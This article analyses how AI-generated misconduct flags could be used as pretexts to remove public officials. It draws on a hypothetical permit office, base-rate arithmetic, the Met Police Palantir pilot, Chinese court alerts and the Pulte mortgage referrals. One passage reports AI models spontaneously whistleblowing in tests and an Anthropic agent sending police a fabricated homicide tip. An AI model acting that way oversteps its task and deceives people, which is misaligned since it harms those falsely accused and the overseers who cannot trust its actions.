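# Political misuse of AI-generated misconduct reports against public officials

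## What a misconduct flag is and whom it can remove

Political misuse of AI-generated misconduct reports means using software that looks for wrongdoing by public officials to remove those whom someone in power wants gone. The subject combines two older ones, detecting corruption and protecting civil servants, judges and regulators from dismissal for political reasons. A misconduct flag is a notice, produced wholly or partly by software, that a named official may have broken a rule or abused a power. An office AI is an AI system that does or assists with the work of a public office and has access to its records. A reporting channel carries the system's reports to people with the power to act on them. The system's controller is whoever can set its instructions, its data or that channel. As of December 2026, no publicly documented case exists in which an office AI's own report was used to purge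 an official. However, police forces, courts and anti-corruption agencies already have many of the components that such a purge would require.

### One report, from records to removal

Suppose that a city office uses an AI system to draft decisions on street-trading permits, and that an official named Keller reads each draft and decides. In one year she rules on 300 applications, 100 of them from traders in one immigrant community. She refuses 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 200. Each refusal cites a ground that the city's rules allow, and no trader could win an appeal using only the file from their own case. If her 105 refusals had been spread evenly across all applicants, about 35 would have gone to traders from that community, and chance alone would almost never produce 60. The AI system calculates the gap from the office's files and sends a report on it.

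This is a pattern report, a flag based on many decisions taken together, each of which may be lawful on its own. There are six steps between the files and Keller's dismissal, and people can intervene at every one.

1. The office keeps records: applications, drafts, decisions, perhaps staff messages and door-pass logs. Someone chooses which of these the software may read, and anyone with the right access can alter or delete them.
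2. The software sorts the decisions and finds a pattern. Its instructions settle whose decisions it examines and which groups it compares.
3. It produces a flag with Keller's name on it. A person has set the size of gap that triggers a flag, and a person may edit the text before it leaves the office.
4. The flag goes to a recipient. A manager or a software filter can stop it on the way, or send it to somebody else.
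5. An investigator pulls the files, interviews Keller and looks for other explanations. Whoever appoints the investigator can narrow the questions, or order Keller to stay at home in the meantime.
6. Someone with authority over the post removes her, or declines to.

London's Metropolitan Police has run something close to this chain on its own staff. In April 2026 it disclosed a pilot with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The force combined staff data it already held and used the software to look for warning signs such as persistent absence, unusual overtime, or low attendance at work alongside a declared second job. Professional Standards, the department that investigates the force's own officers, then took over. Within one week, this led to two arrests and the suspension of two more officers. The force also began assessing 98 officers for abuse of the shift-rostering system and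 42 senior leaders for staying away from the office. The force says automation supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it.

At least one case has ended in dismissal. James Deller headed the force's 1,200 special constables, who are volunteer officers. LBC's *Met's most senior special constable sacked after AI tool found sexual content* reports that Palantir's software and the force's monitoring of work devices helped find intimate images of a woman that he had taken with his work phone. The force suspended him in May and dismissed him after an accelerated misconduct hearing. Nothing in the public account suggests a political motive. A hearing could also examine the images themselves, whereas the evidence against Keller is a ratio.

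The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, objected to the way the pilot began, complaining that the force had not told it about the analysis (Police Professional, *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home*, 2026). Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, examined the force's data protection assessment and found gaps in governance around surveillance, transparency and staff consultation. On December 2 the head of Palantir's British business told a London Assembly committee that a pilot on "integrity problems within the Met" was still running (Jaffer, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*, 2026).

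### Why discretion shows only in bulk

Lawyers call an act ministerial when the law leaves the official no choice. For example, Keller must register a trader's application if the trader has paid the fee and filled in the form. An act is discretionary when the law lets the official choose among several outcomes, as when the rules allow Keller to refuse a stall that would obstruct the street too much. Software can detect a breach of a ministerial duty from a single file by applying a fixed rule, such as checking whether an application was registered once the trader had paid and completed the form.

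Officials abuse their discretion when they make a lawful choice for a reason the law forbids, such as prejudice, spite or a favor owed. The abuse is seldom visible in a single file, because the stated ground is plausible and one the law allows. It becomes visible, if at all, when someone compares decisions and finds that the same ground counted heavily against some applicants and lightly against others.

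American immigration courts offer an example that doesn't involve AI. In Roll Call's *DOJ changed hiring to promote restrictive immigration judges* (2019), Laura Lynch of the American Immigration Lawyers Association observed that asylum grant rates vary widely between judges, which suggested that the outcome may depend on who hears the case. A single ruling could not have shown this. In June 2025 Owen, the acting director of the agency that runs these courts, used similar reasoning in a warning. Her memo, *Neutrality and Impartiality in Immigration Court Proceedings* (2025), described a judge who grants a motion because it helps the migrant and denies an identical one because it helps the government. Owen wrote that such unexplained differences "may also be evidence of bias" and that biased judges could face discipline. She added that nothing in the memo required a particular outcome in any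 case.

The same agency, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), had earlier rejected judging its judges by their totals. Its *Myths vs. Facts About Immigration Proceedings* (2020) states that a quota of grants or denials would override their independent judgment. The two positions are consistent in principle, since comparing identical motions is different from counting outcomes. But identical motions are rare, and the easiest measure for software to compute is a grant rate.

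Keller's refusal totals could arise even if she treated nobody differently because of origin. Suppose that every official in the office refuses 70 percent of applications for late-night food stalls and 20 percent of those for ordinary stalls. If 80 of the community's 100 applications were for late-night stalls, its traders would lose 56 of those and 4 ordinary ones, or 60 in total. If only 10 of the other 200 applications were for late-night stalls, those applicants would lose 7 and 38, or 45 in total. These totals match Keller's exactly. The late-night policy may still be unfair, but it is not her misconduct. A report that left out the type of stall would wrongly implicate her, even though all its numbers were accurate.

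Some Chinese courts already compare decisions in this way by machine. The Diplomat (2019) described early work on an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differ significantly from those in similar cases. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe a later stage, in which an alert appears while the ruling is still a draft. The judge must then justify the deviation to the court's leadership before going on, whatever the merits of the case. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar.

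People want such tools because colleagues can miss misconduct or be reluctant to report it. Keller's colleagues see a fraction of her files, have their own work to do, and would have to keep sharing an office with her after reporting her. The OECD, the intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy states, describes in *AI in Government* how oversight bodies use AI to search large volumes of records for suspicious patterns that people would otherwise miss. For the same reasons, some writers propose that AI systems working inside an organization should report wrongdoing themselves. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes this for AI companies, partly because people who report wrongdoing can lose their careers.

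### The three recipients

A superior is the nearest recipient and usually the fastest. Keller's department head knows the work, may spot the late-night stalls at once, and can move, suspend or discipline her. The department head may also have private reasons to want her gone. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, has described a Chinese court system in which the superior is a higher-ranked court. Each court can set in advance which kinds of case the software flags. The software warns the higher court, and a human then makes a judgment about the case.

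An inspector general works inside a government agency, investigates its waste, fraud and misconduct, and should be independent of its head. That independence is why a flag would be sent there, but the office depends on others for its powers. Atlanta's inspector general resigned in 2025 in protest at new limits on her authority. The woman the mayor chose to run the office later found evidence of criminal activity in at least one of the cases that the office's staff had wanted outside agencies to take up. A year on, she had referred none of those cases to law enforcement, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Whistleblowers’ plea rocked Atlanta City Hall, then fizzled* (2026). These events didn't involve AI, but a flag sent to that office would have faced the same limits.

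A court is the slowest of the three and gives the official the most protection. It generally acts only when someone brings a case, it hears the official's side, and it can demand the records behind a report. A refused trader might sue the city and offer the pattern report as evidence of discrimination. The court could then annul the refusals, but in most systems Keller's employer would decide whether to dismiss her, and a court would review that decision only if she challenged it.

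Some designs combine recipients. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes escalating reports from internal compliance staff to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. Recipients also choose which reports to pursue. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, received a referral from the Metropolitan Police about 11 people connected with Charing Cross police station. It told one of the serving officers that it would not investigate, because it had no indication of a breach. Software may take over part of this sorting. In *Efficient AI-driven allegation screening*, Sereewatthanawut, Sriphon and colleagues describe a prototype they built for the first screening of complaints at Thailand's National Anti-Corruption Commission. With such a tool, one program could produce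 a flag and another could determine how soon a person reads it.

### Officials with and without protection

How a flag can affect Keller depends on the terms of her appointment. If she serves at will, her superior may dismiss her for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. The superior does not legally need a flag, but may find one useful for explaining the dismissal to the press or the city council. If she has for-cause protection, a legal rule that her employer may remove her only for a sufficient reason, the pattern report may provide that reason. Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook, two Supreme Court cases about removals by the president, concerned how much protection American law still gives senior officials.

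A change in the rules can affect, within months, whether the same evidence is enough to remove an official. The Metropolitan Police used to push officers out by withdrawing their vetting, the security clearance that the job requires. In 18 months, 96 officers lost their jobs or resigned in this way, according to the Metropolitan Police's statement *Commissioner law ruling leaves policing in a hopeless position*. A court ruling blocked the practice in February 2025, but new national regulations that took effect in May made dismissal automatic when an officer loses clearance. By spring 2026 the force had dismissed its first officer under the new rules, based on written warnings dating back to 2015, and was considering 84 more cases.

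A misconduct flag can keep an official away from work even if the official is later cleared. In one case that didn't involve AI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency investigated six officials and placed them on leave over a polygraph test that its acting director allegedly failed. The agency later dropped the investigation and cleared them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Drops Probe Into Officials Over Polygraph Dispute*. Members of Congress called the treatment retaliation, but no independent inquiry has established that.

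Protection from dismissal also makes evidence of misconduct more valuable to a superior who wants to remove someone. In Henry County, Georgia, policy required three performance evaluations before a dismissal. The county's ethics board found that the budget director had "predetermined" the firing of an employee and had put false evaluations in her file, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta budget director publicly reprimanded for misusing position, improperly firing staff*. A superior who could dismiss at will would not have needed the false evaluations. The central difficulty with flags from an office AI is that their usefulness also makes them worth capturing. The report on Keller can end the career of an official who abuses her power, so anyone who wants to remove a disfavored official for some other reason has a motive to control such reports. Köbis (2022) made a related argument that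 anti-corruption AI can consolidate existing power and create new risks of corruption when governments use it, but can help keep officials in check when citizens and journalists use it.

### What is documented and what is hypothetical

Officials have already lost their liberty or their jobs after software flagged them. In January 2025 an anti-corruption agency in the Chinese province of Zhejiang detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, after an AI system flagged possible misconduct in public tenders. Investigators found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor (2026), links the system's alerts directly to disciplinary action. The details come from the state broadcaster CCTV, which has a strong incentive to present the system as a success. Even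 so, an investigator CCTV quoted claimed only that the data gave "useful leads" for people to follow step by step, as *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects* reports. An older Chinese program called Zero Trust searched for irregular financial movements by civil servants and identified more than 8,700 of them, according to U4, an anti-corruption research center in Norway.

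In Zhejiang and in London, investigators used the software to search for misconduct by officials. Keller's AI system instead does the office's ordinary work and reports any misconduct it comes across. AI models have done something similar in tests. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes a document in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged such behavior and called it "unintended". The closest event outside such tests is a false report that neither came from an office AI nor accused an official. In July 2026, an Anthropic model running an automated test on websites sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. A spam filter caught the tip, and no investigator received it, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police*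 (2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the submission until September 28.

Removals that look political have not needed AI. The Trump administration fired the New York immigration judges with the highest rates of granting asylum, according to Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*. Anyone with a list of those rates could have identified them. But a match between grant rates and firings does not prove the motive. Law360's *Judges See An Immigration Court Gutted From Inside* describes a Boston judge who lost his post even though he had denied 76 percent of asylum claims, compared with a national average of 58 percent. He had once worked at a firm that represented noncitizens.

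No known case yet combines an office AI that reports an official in the course of its ordinary work with a controller who uses that report to remove her for another reason. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an official under investigation may never learn that software prompted it, and public bodies disclose little about the tools they use. All 43 police forces in England and Wales signed up in 2023 to a common standard for recording their algorithms, but according to Jaffer, a campaigner from the human rights group Liberty told the London Assembly in December 2026 that very few had put it into practice.

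## What makes the use of a flag political

Anyone who removes an official for misconduct has to give a reason, which is the stated ground. The operating ground is the reason that moved the person who decided. A controller makes political use of a flag when the two grounds differ because the controller disfavors the official for something other than the alleged misconduct, and without that disfavor would not have examined her or would not have removed her. The misconduct is then a pretext, and courts have their own tests for pretext.

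Applying this definition to Keller, the permit official, means asking whether her department head would still have examined and dismissed her if his attitude toward her had been different but her files and the city's rules had been the same. Nobody can rerun events this way, so the evidence usually comes from comparators, other officials in a similar position. The head's motive may be party loyalty, an unwelcome ruling or a private feud. All of these count as political, because in each case he serves his own purposes with a power he holds for the public.

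### Four cases and some mixed motives

Suppose Keller is one of twelve permit officials. In two of the four cases below, Brandt, her department head, bears her no ill will. In the other two, he wants her gone because she refused to cancel the permits of traders who had put up posters for the mayor's opponent.

| | Brandt has no other reason to remove her | Brandt wants her gone over the posters |
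|---|---|---|
| **The flag is true** | He examines all twelve officials, confirms that Keller refused traders because of their origin, and dismisses her. This is ordinary discipline. | Keller did discriminate, and so did three colleagues. Brandt has the AI system examine only Keller and dismisses her. This is political use. |
| **The flag is false** | The report leaves out the type of stall. Brandt believes it and dismisses her. This is an honest error. | Brandt knows that the type of stall explains her refusals and uses the report anyway. This is political use, and also a deception. |

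A flag's accuracy determines which row it belongs in, but flags in either row can be used politically. An auditor who tested the software could catch the two false flags but would pass the true one, even though Brandt chose Keller and spared three colleagues who had done the same thing. The same question of selective targeting can arise without an office AI, as it did when the US government referred several officials for alleged mortgage fraud.

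Motives are often mixed. Suppose Brandt has always dismissed every official who discriminates, and is also delighted to lose Keller. He would have dismissed her anyway, so his delight does not make the dismissal political. Now suppose the office normally gives a written warning for a first offense, but Brandt dismisses Keller instead because of the posters. That dismissal is political, even if the examination was honest.

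When a good reason and a bad one would each have been enough alone for a removal, the definition classes the removal as not political. The drawback is that a controller with a bad motive then escapes the charge. Avraham and Statman (2013), in *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, ask whether a deserved punishment can be unjust, and they leave this kind of case open. Condemning every decision that involved a bad motive would be worse, since an official could then escape discipline by showing that her superior disliked her.

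### Error, bias, retaliation and "corrupt AI"

Statistical bias can look political even when the person running the software has no hostile intent. *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2022) describes a Brazilian project called MARA, which computes a corruption score for individuals from data on past convictions. If political agendas drove some of the prosecutions behind those convictions, the score reflects those agendas even when the person now running the software is impartial. That person's use of the score is not political, but it becomes political if they learn that the score exaggerates the guilt of opponents and keep using it for that reason.

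The official may suffer equally in either case, because a public accusation of corruption does irreversible damage to a reputation, as Köbis and colleagues point out. But the remedies differ, because better data can correct an error or a bias, while Brandt could misuse even a perfect system.

Researchers who measure purges also try to distinguish them from discipline. *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (2025), a study of Venezuela, uses one variable for removing judges on arbitrary and typically political grounds and another for removing or otherwise disciplining them after serious misconduct. Brandt's political use of a true flag fits both variables, because Keller was guilty and he removed her over the posters.

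Retaliation against a whistleblower punishes a person for reporting wrongdoing, and it can take many forms, such as a transfer or a bad evaluation. Political use always works through a flag, but the target need not have reported anything. If Keller had told the press about Brandt's order and he had then directed the AI system against her in response, that would have been both retaliation and political use. Laws against retaliation usually protect people who have made a report, so they may do little to protect an official whom the controller dislikes for her rulings or her party.

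The closest established concept is "corrupt AI". *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence* (Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill, 2022), a working paper for the anti-corruption organization Transparency International, defines it as the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. The abuse can lie in how they design, manipulate or apply a system. Brandt could commission software that looks for faults only in officials who have crossed him, delete the stall types from its data, or point an accurate system at Keller alone. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) specifies that the abuse must be intentional, which excludes honest errors. The requirement of private gain fits political misuse less well, because a controller who removes an official to advance a policy he sincerely believes in may gain nothing personally and still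 have used her misconduct as a pretext.

### The argument that guilty is guilty

Suppose that Keller did discriminate and that Brandt admits he singled her out over the posters. He can still defend the dismissal with three premises:

1. Keller discriminated against traders.
2. An official who does that deserves to lose her post.
3. What Keller deserves depends on what she did, and not on how Brandt treated other people or why he acted.

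If all three are true, she got what she deserved and his motive is irrelevant. Van den Haag (1986) defended the third premise for the death penalty in *The Ultimate Punishment*, and his reasoning applies here by analogy. "Guilt is personal," he wrote. He argued that even if a state executed guilty black people and spared guilty white people, or chose among the guilty by lottery, those it executed would deserve their punishment no less. He added that criminals voluntarily risk legal punishment, and that unequal justice is better than letting people escape punishment for the sake of equality. The argument is somewhat stronger for public office, because removing an official also protects people. Traders who apply next year will benefit from a fairer official whatever Brandt's motive was.

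The first premise becomes doubtful when an enemy has chosen the target. Brandt has little reason to ask about late-night stalls, which might explain everything. Nathanson raised a similar doubt against van den Haag, arguing that a state should execute nobody if it cannot be confident that those it executes deserve to die. But in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985), he also held that arbitrariness weighs especially heavily against executions, because death is far more severe than other punishments and seems unnecessary for public safety. Dismissal is less severe, since a city can reinstate Keller and pay her lost wages, and it may be necessary to protect traders. The defense can therefore answer the doubt by having someone independent of Brandt investigate and confirm that Keller discriminated.

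Even then, Brandt has treated her differently from three colleagues who did the same. Avraham and Statman do not object to unequal treatment in itself. If a prison had room for only one of two equally guilty people, a judge could toss a coin, and the loser would have no grounds for complaint. But a judge who imposed the same deserved sentence out of racism would wrong the prisoner. They also imagine a mayor who closes a black owner's store for breaking environmental rules but leaves open all the other stores that broke them. In their view, an official's power belongs to the state, so an official who uses it to settle a feud abandons the role, and the act loses its legitimacy.

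Their account of disrespect fits Brandt only in part. It chiefly concerns contempt for groups that others regard as inferior, and they extend it to personal hatred with some hesitation. Brandt may respect Keller and merely find her in the way. The point about borrowed power applies to him more directly, since the city gave him authority over discipline, but not so that he could punish her over the posters. On their account, a tainted motive does not cancel the whole penalty. They lean toward reducing it significantly, though not necessarily to the level given to people who were treated more leniently. For Keller, that might mean a suspension.

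Brandt may use this defense to tell Keller that she has no complaint, but Van den Haag also held that justice requires punishing as many of the guilty as possible. By that standard, Brandt has failed to do justice to the three colleagues he spared.

Sparing allies also weakens deterrence. Suppose the office can examine three of its twelve officials each year. If it draws names at random, each official has a 25 percent chance of being examined. If Brandt instead draws the three names at random from the four officials he dislikes, each of those four has a 75 percent chance and the other eight have none. The office carries out the same number of examinations, but two-thirds of its officials can now discriminate without risking one. Total misconduct may still fall if the four were the worst offenders and they behave better as a result, but that depends on facts about the office that can't be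 established by the argument from guilt.

The officials who stay have seen three colleagues with records similar to Keller's keep their jobs, and some know about the posters. They too can reasonably conclude that officials lose their posts for refusing Brandt. Keller's guilt does not answer this objection, because the harm falls on other officials and on the traders whose permits Brandt wants canceled. Brandt could reduce this harm by disciplining the three colleagues as well, or by leaving the decision about Keller to someone else.

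The defense does show that a bad motive should not clear the official. Otherwise, an official could gain immunity by making an enemy of her superior. Keller and Brandt may both deserve to lose their posts, in Brandt's case for the way he removed her.

### The claim of elected leaders

Another defense is that voters choose a mayor or a president to carry out a program, and they cannot vote out a permit official who obstructs it. Rules that protect such officials can also protect laziness, prejudice or resistance to lawful policy, and the people who benefit may call this independence. In *Political Targeting in Democracies*, the political scientist Chappell Lawson, who once worked at US Customs and Border Protection, lists ways that officials resist improper orders. These include demanding the order in writing, "forgetting" it, and delaying until it no longer matters. Officials can use the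 same methods against a proper order that they dislike.

A newly elected leader may have good reason to want an office AI if the office is corrupt. Köbis and colleagues describe a "corruption trap", in which police officers halt investigations for bribes and prosecutors choose cases to suit a political agenda. Software that such people cannot tamper with might help the leader escape this trap. The leader might then remove mostly a predecessor's appointees because they were the ones taking bribes. A one-sided list of removals is therefore weak evidence of political use until someone has examined the leader's own appointees in the same way.

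The definition of political use is compatible with much of this view. In the United States, the president can dismiss at will the political appointees who fill the top posts of most agencies. A president who removes one over a policy disagreement, and says so, may be acting unwisely but is not misusing a flag, because the stated reason is the real one.

Officials with for-cause protection are a harder case. Some supporters of executive control regard that protection as illegitimate because it prevents an elected leader from directing officials for whom voters hold the leader responsible. If they are right, that is a reason to repeal the protection or challenge it in court, but not to use a misconduct charge as a pretext for removal. Voters can judge a leader who openly fires officials for resisting a program, but a pretext hides the real reason from the voters whose authority the leader claims.

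### Who goes along, and how removals add up

Brandt needs other people to act on a flag. Lawson studied what makes officials go along with improper orders by speaking informally with several dozen current and former American officials and presenting scenarios to about half a dozen in structured interviews. The main considerations were the damage to their careers from defying a superior, their commitment to law and ethics, and their attitudes toward the president. Fear of career damage mattered far more than hope of reward. Almost all the officials named things they would refuse to do, commonly including crimes. Faced with a doubtful order, most preferred to deflect it, and they were reluctant to leak it or to speak to Congress without approval. Lawson presents these findings as hints, not as a systematic test. They mainly concern orders against a president's opponents, and none of the scenarios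 involved AI.

Even so, they suggest why a flag would be useful to Brandt. Lawson observes that improper orders are often made to look proper. An investigator told to "look into Keller" may ask why, whereas an instruction to follow up a numbered alert sounds routine. Lawson also found that some officials might push the limits further against a target they believed to be corrupt, and a flag can create that belief. Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* adds that complex software makes manipulation harder to detect and makes the person who abuses it feel more distant from the victim.

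Needing many people to carry out an abuse helps protect against it. In one of Lawson's scenarios, an order to harass a political opponent at an airport passes from the White House to the head of the customs agency, then to a local manager and on to front-line officers. Any of them can refuse it, report it or leak it. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing an official on a pretext requires five people to cooperate, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five cooperate is about 17 percent. If two of them are replaced by loyalists who never refuse, the chance rises to about 34 percent, and with four loyalists it reaches 70 percent.

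Software that takes over two of the five jobs and follows its instructions has the same effect as filling those jobs with two loyalists. Transparency International similarly notes that when fewer people are involved in a process, fewer could blow the whistle on its abuse. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar applies the idea to whole societies. Large undertakings now require persuading many workers that the work is at least acceptable, and Hadshar argues that AI could remove that need. Hadshar's scenarios are speculative and far more extreme than a purge of one office.

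Each removal can make the next one easier. When Keller goes, Brandt can fill her post with someone loyal. If he then removes the investigator who questioned the flag, later flags will meet less resistance. The remaining officials see what happens to those who refuse, which was the worry Lawson's interviewees shared. After a few removals Brandt may not need any more, because people will do what he wants without being threatened. Dismissals can therefore fall while his control grows, so a low count does not prove that an office is healthy.

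Lawson describes a similar process in national government, which involves finding allies in the civil service, promoting them, and moving committed supporters into key appointed posts. Because this takes time, he considers term limits a crucial barrier. In the United States, he counted at most a few hundred senior posts that matter for targeting opponents, about two dozen of them crucial. Almost all the posts either require Senate confirmation or go to career civil servants. In 2022, before the recent firings of immigration judges, he thought American democracy was more likely to break down over a contested election than through this process.

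The slowness he relies on may be less dependable where one system covers a whole civil service. China's Zero Trust program cross-referenced 150 databases, including bank statements and property transfers, to look for corruption in a public workforce of more than 60 million. A leader recruiting confederates office by office would need years to reach that many officials, but changing such a program's instructions could affect all of them at once. Köbis and colleagues warn that governments could use such tools to identify and remove opponents, but they do not report that anyone used Zero Trust this way.

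## Choosing whom the AI examines

The easiest way for Brandt to misuse an accurate system is to choose whose files it reads. He can make a selective request, an order to examine some officials but not others in the same position, without altering any records or the resulting report. This works because a wide enough search will find something that looks like misconduct in almost anyone's records. To judge how much a flag on Keller matters, an investigator needs the base rate, the share of all officials who would get the same flag if everyone were examined, but Brandt has no reason to calculate it.

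### Why a wide search finds something on almost anyone

Suppose the office AI can run 200 different checks on an official's records. One looks for late decisions, another for unusual overtime, another for refusals that fall heavily on one group, and so on. Each check has a false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags an official who has done nothing wrong. Call that rate a, and the number of checks n. An honest official passes a single check with probability 1 − a. If the checks are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, she passes all of them with probability (1 − a)^n. The probability that at least one check flags her is the remainder:

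P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − a)^n

If each check has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an honest official who is checked 200 times has about an 87 percent chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^200). The chance is about 10 percent with ten checks and about 50 percent with 69. If Brandt would be content to be rid of any one of four honest officials he dislikes, and each is checked 200 times, the chance that none of them is flagged is about 3 in 10,000.

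A flag from a search like this is very weak evidence. Take 10,000 officials, of whom 5 percent, or 500, really abuse their powers, and suppose that the search flags 99 percent of the abusers. That makes 495 people. The same search also flags about 8,227 of the 9,500 honest officials. Of the 8,722 officials with a flag, only 495 are abusers, or 5.7 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

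P(abuser, given a flag) = (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.866) ≈ 0.057

The search flags honest officials almost as often as guilty ones, so a flag barely raises the probability that an official is an abuser from its level of 5 percent before the search.

If a single check caught 99 percent of abusers and had the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, a flag from it would raise the probability from 5 to about 84 percent. Brandt can exploit the gap between the two figures without lying. He tells an investigator that a check which wrongly flags only one honest official in a hundred has flagged Keller, and he leaves out the other 199 checks. If the investigator had the office run all 200 checks on all twelve permit officials, about ten would be flagged at least once even if all twelve were honest.

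The same arithmetic applies to real but trivial breaches. If a is the share of officials who have broken some minor rule, and there are 200 such rules, nearly everyone has broken at least one. These flags are accurate, so Keller can't rebut them by proving an error. She can only show that her colleagues did the same, which requires their records.

### What changes when the checks overlap

Real checks are rarely independent. If Keller spends three months on sick leave, her attendance drops, her files run late, and she decides an unusual number of cases in the week she returns. One innocent cause has set off three checks. This overlap lowers the chance that an honest official is flagged. Suppose the 200 checks fall into 20 groups of ten, and the ten in each group always raise flags together. The office then effectively has 20 independent checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls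 from 87 to 18 percent. A flag now raises the probability of abuse from 5 to about 22 percent, if the search still catches 99 percent of abusers. If all 200 checks raised flags together, they would be equivalent to one check, and a flag would again raise the probability to 84 percent.

But overlap also undermines the remedy of ignoring officials with only one or two flags. With 200 independent checks, an honest official has two flags on average, and only about 5 percent of honest officials have five or more. Requiring five flags to open a case would therefore remove most false alarms. If the checks instead overlap in groups of ten, each false alarm produces ten flags. The five-flag rule then screens out none of the flagged officials, and 18 percent of honest officials meet the threshold with records that look damning. If a report lists "ten separate indicators" against Keller, all ten could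 result from one bout of flu.

Two checks that cannot both flag the same official will flag slightly more honest officials in total than two independent checks would. For example, no official can both refuse too many permits and grant too many. If the check for each has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the two together flag 2 percent of honest officials, compared with 1.99 percent if they were independent.

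None of these figures comes from a working system. An office would have to measure its own false-alarm rates and overlaps, which it could do only by running the checks on people it does not suspect.

### The mortgage referrals

The closest American case concerns who chose which home loans to examine. William Pulte directs the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and chairs both companies. In 2025 he referred four people to the Justice Department for suspected mortgage fraud: Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator; Letitia James, the attorney general of New York; Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank; and Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman.

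Most of the accusations involve a common promise in loan documents. Lenders charge less for a mortgage on the borrower's main home, because people are less likely to default on the house they live in, and in return the borrower normally promises to live there for at least a year. Pulte estimates that the discount is usually a quarter to half a percentage point, ProPublica reports. At the low end, that saves around $75 a month on a half-million-dollar loan. Making this promise for two houses may look like fraud, but a lawyer told ProPublica that fraud requires the borrower to know that the statement is false. Loan records can show that someone signed twice, but they seldom show what the borrower intended or told the lender, so a match in the records has the same weakness as the ratio in Keller's files.

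Pulte referred Schiff in May 2025. In 2003, after his election to the House, Schiff had taken out a mortgage on a Maryland house as his main home, while also claiming a main home in his California district. He refinanced the Maryland house several times as a main home before reclassifying it as a second home in 2020. His representatives said that the lenders knew he worked on both coasts and that he had consulted a House lawyer. The investigation produced no charges, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Busted Building Dirt File on MAGA Rival*.

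James had won a civil fraud case against Trump's company. In April 2025, a month before the Schiff referral, Pulte alleged that she had falsely declared a house in Virginia as her main home, although her office required her to live in New York. Her lawyer said that she was helping a relative buy it and had told the broker she would not live there. Prosecutors indicted her in October 2025 for bank fraud and for making false statements to a lender, and she pleaded not guilty. A judge dismissed the case because the appointment of the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, was invalid, so the court never decided whether James had committed fraud. Two grand juries then refused to indict her again, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*. After the first accusation failed, Pulte ran a different check on the same person, and in March 2026 he sent two more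 referrals to prosecutors in Illinois and Florida. Collins reported in *Top Trump housing official issues new criminal referral for New York AG* that these alleged insurance fraud, apparently over the same house, and cited posts on X by a longtime legal adviser to Trump.

Cook's case has had the largest consequences. In August 2025 Pulte published screenshots of her mortgage applications, which showed that she had signed mortgages on homes in Michigan and Georgia within about two weeks in 2021, describing each as her main home. He later added a third property, in Massachusetts, which she had described as a second home in loan documents and as an investment in later disclosures, and wrote, "3 strikes and you're out." Trump, who wanted the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, announced that he was firing her. Her lawyers called the description of the Georgia condominium as her main home an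 "entirely inadvertent oversight" and said that other records correctly described it as a vacation home, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Lisa Cook allegedly do?*.

Mother Jones' *Trump tries—yet again—to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that the Justice Department issued subpoenas but no criminal case followed. Cook remains in office under a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that did not decide whether her conduct was sufficient cause for removal. Trump has since appointed three members of his administration to hear the allegations. Their closed hearing was moved from November 5 to December 14, and Cook has refused to attend. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

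Swalwell faces no reported charge over his mortgage. He sued Pulte in November 2025, alleging that Pulte "combed through private records of political opponents to silence them" (quoted in Mortgage Professional America's *Watchdog opens investigation into FHFA’s Pulte*).

The referrals have produced one indictment, which was dismissed, and no convictions. They have still placed a heavy burden on the targets. Cook has spent more than a year fighting to keep her post over a document she signed before taking office.

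### How many other officials have similar loans

Pulte said that anyone claiming two primary residences was acting improperly, and that "we will refer it for criminal investigation." ProPublica searched financial disclosures, county records and mortgage data and found that at least three members of Trump's cabinet had two mortgages for homes claimed as primary residences. *Trump's Own Mortgages Match His Description of Mortgage Fraud, Records Reveal* (Elliott, Faturechi and Mierjeski, 2025) then found that Trump had done the same in the 1990s.

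| Borrower | Houses declared as a main home | Time between the loans | Known referral by Pulte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Cook | Michigan and Georgia, 2021 | About two weeks | Yes |
| Lori Chavez-DeRemer, then labor secretary | Oregon and Arizona, 2021 | About two months | None |
| Sean Duffy, transportation secretary | New Jersey, 2021, and Washington, 2025 | More than three years | None |
| Lee Zeldin, environment chief | New York, 2007, and Washington, 2024 | About 17 years | None |
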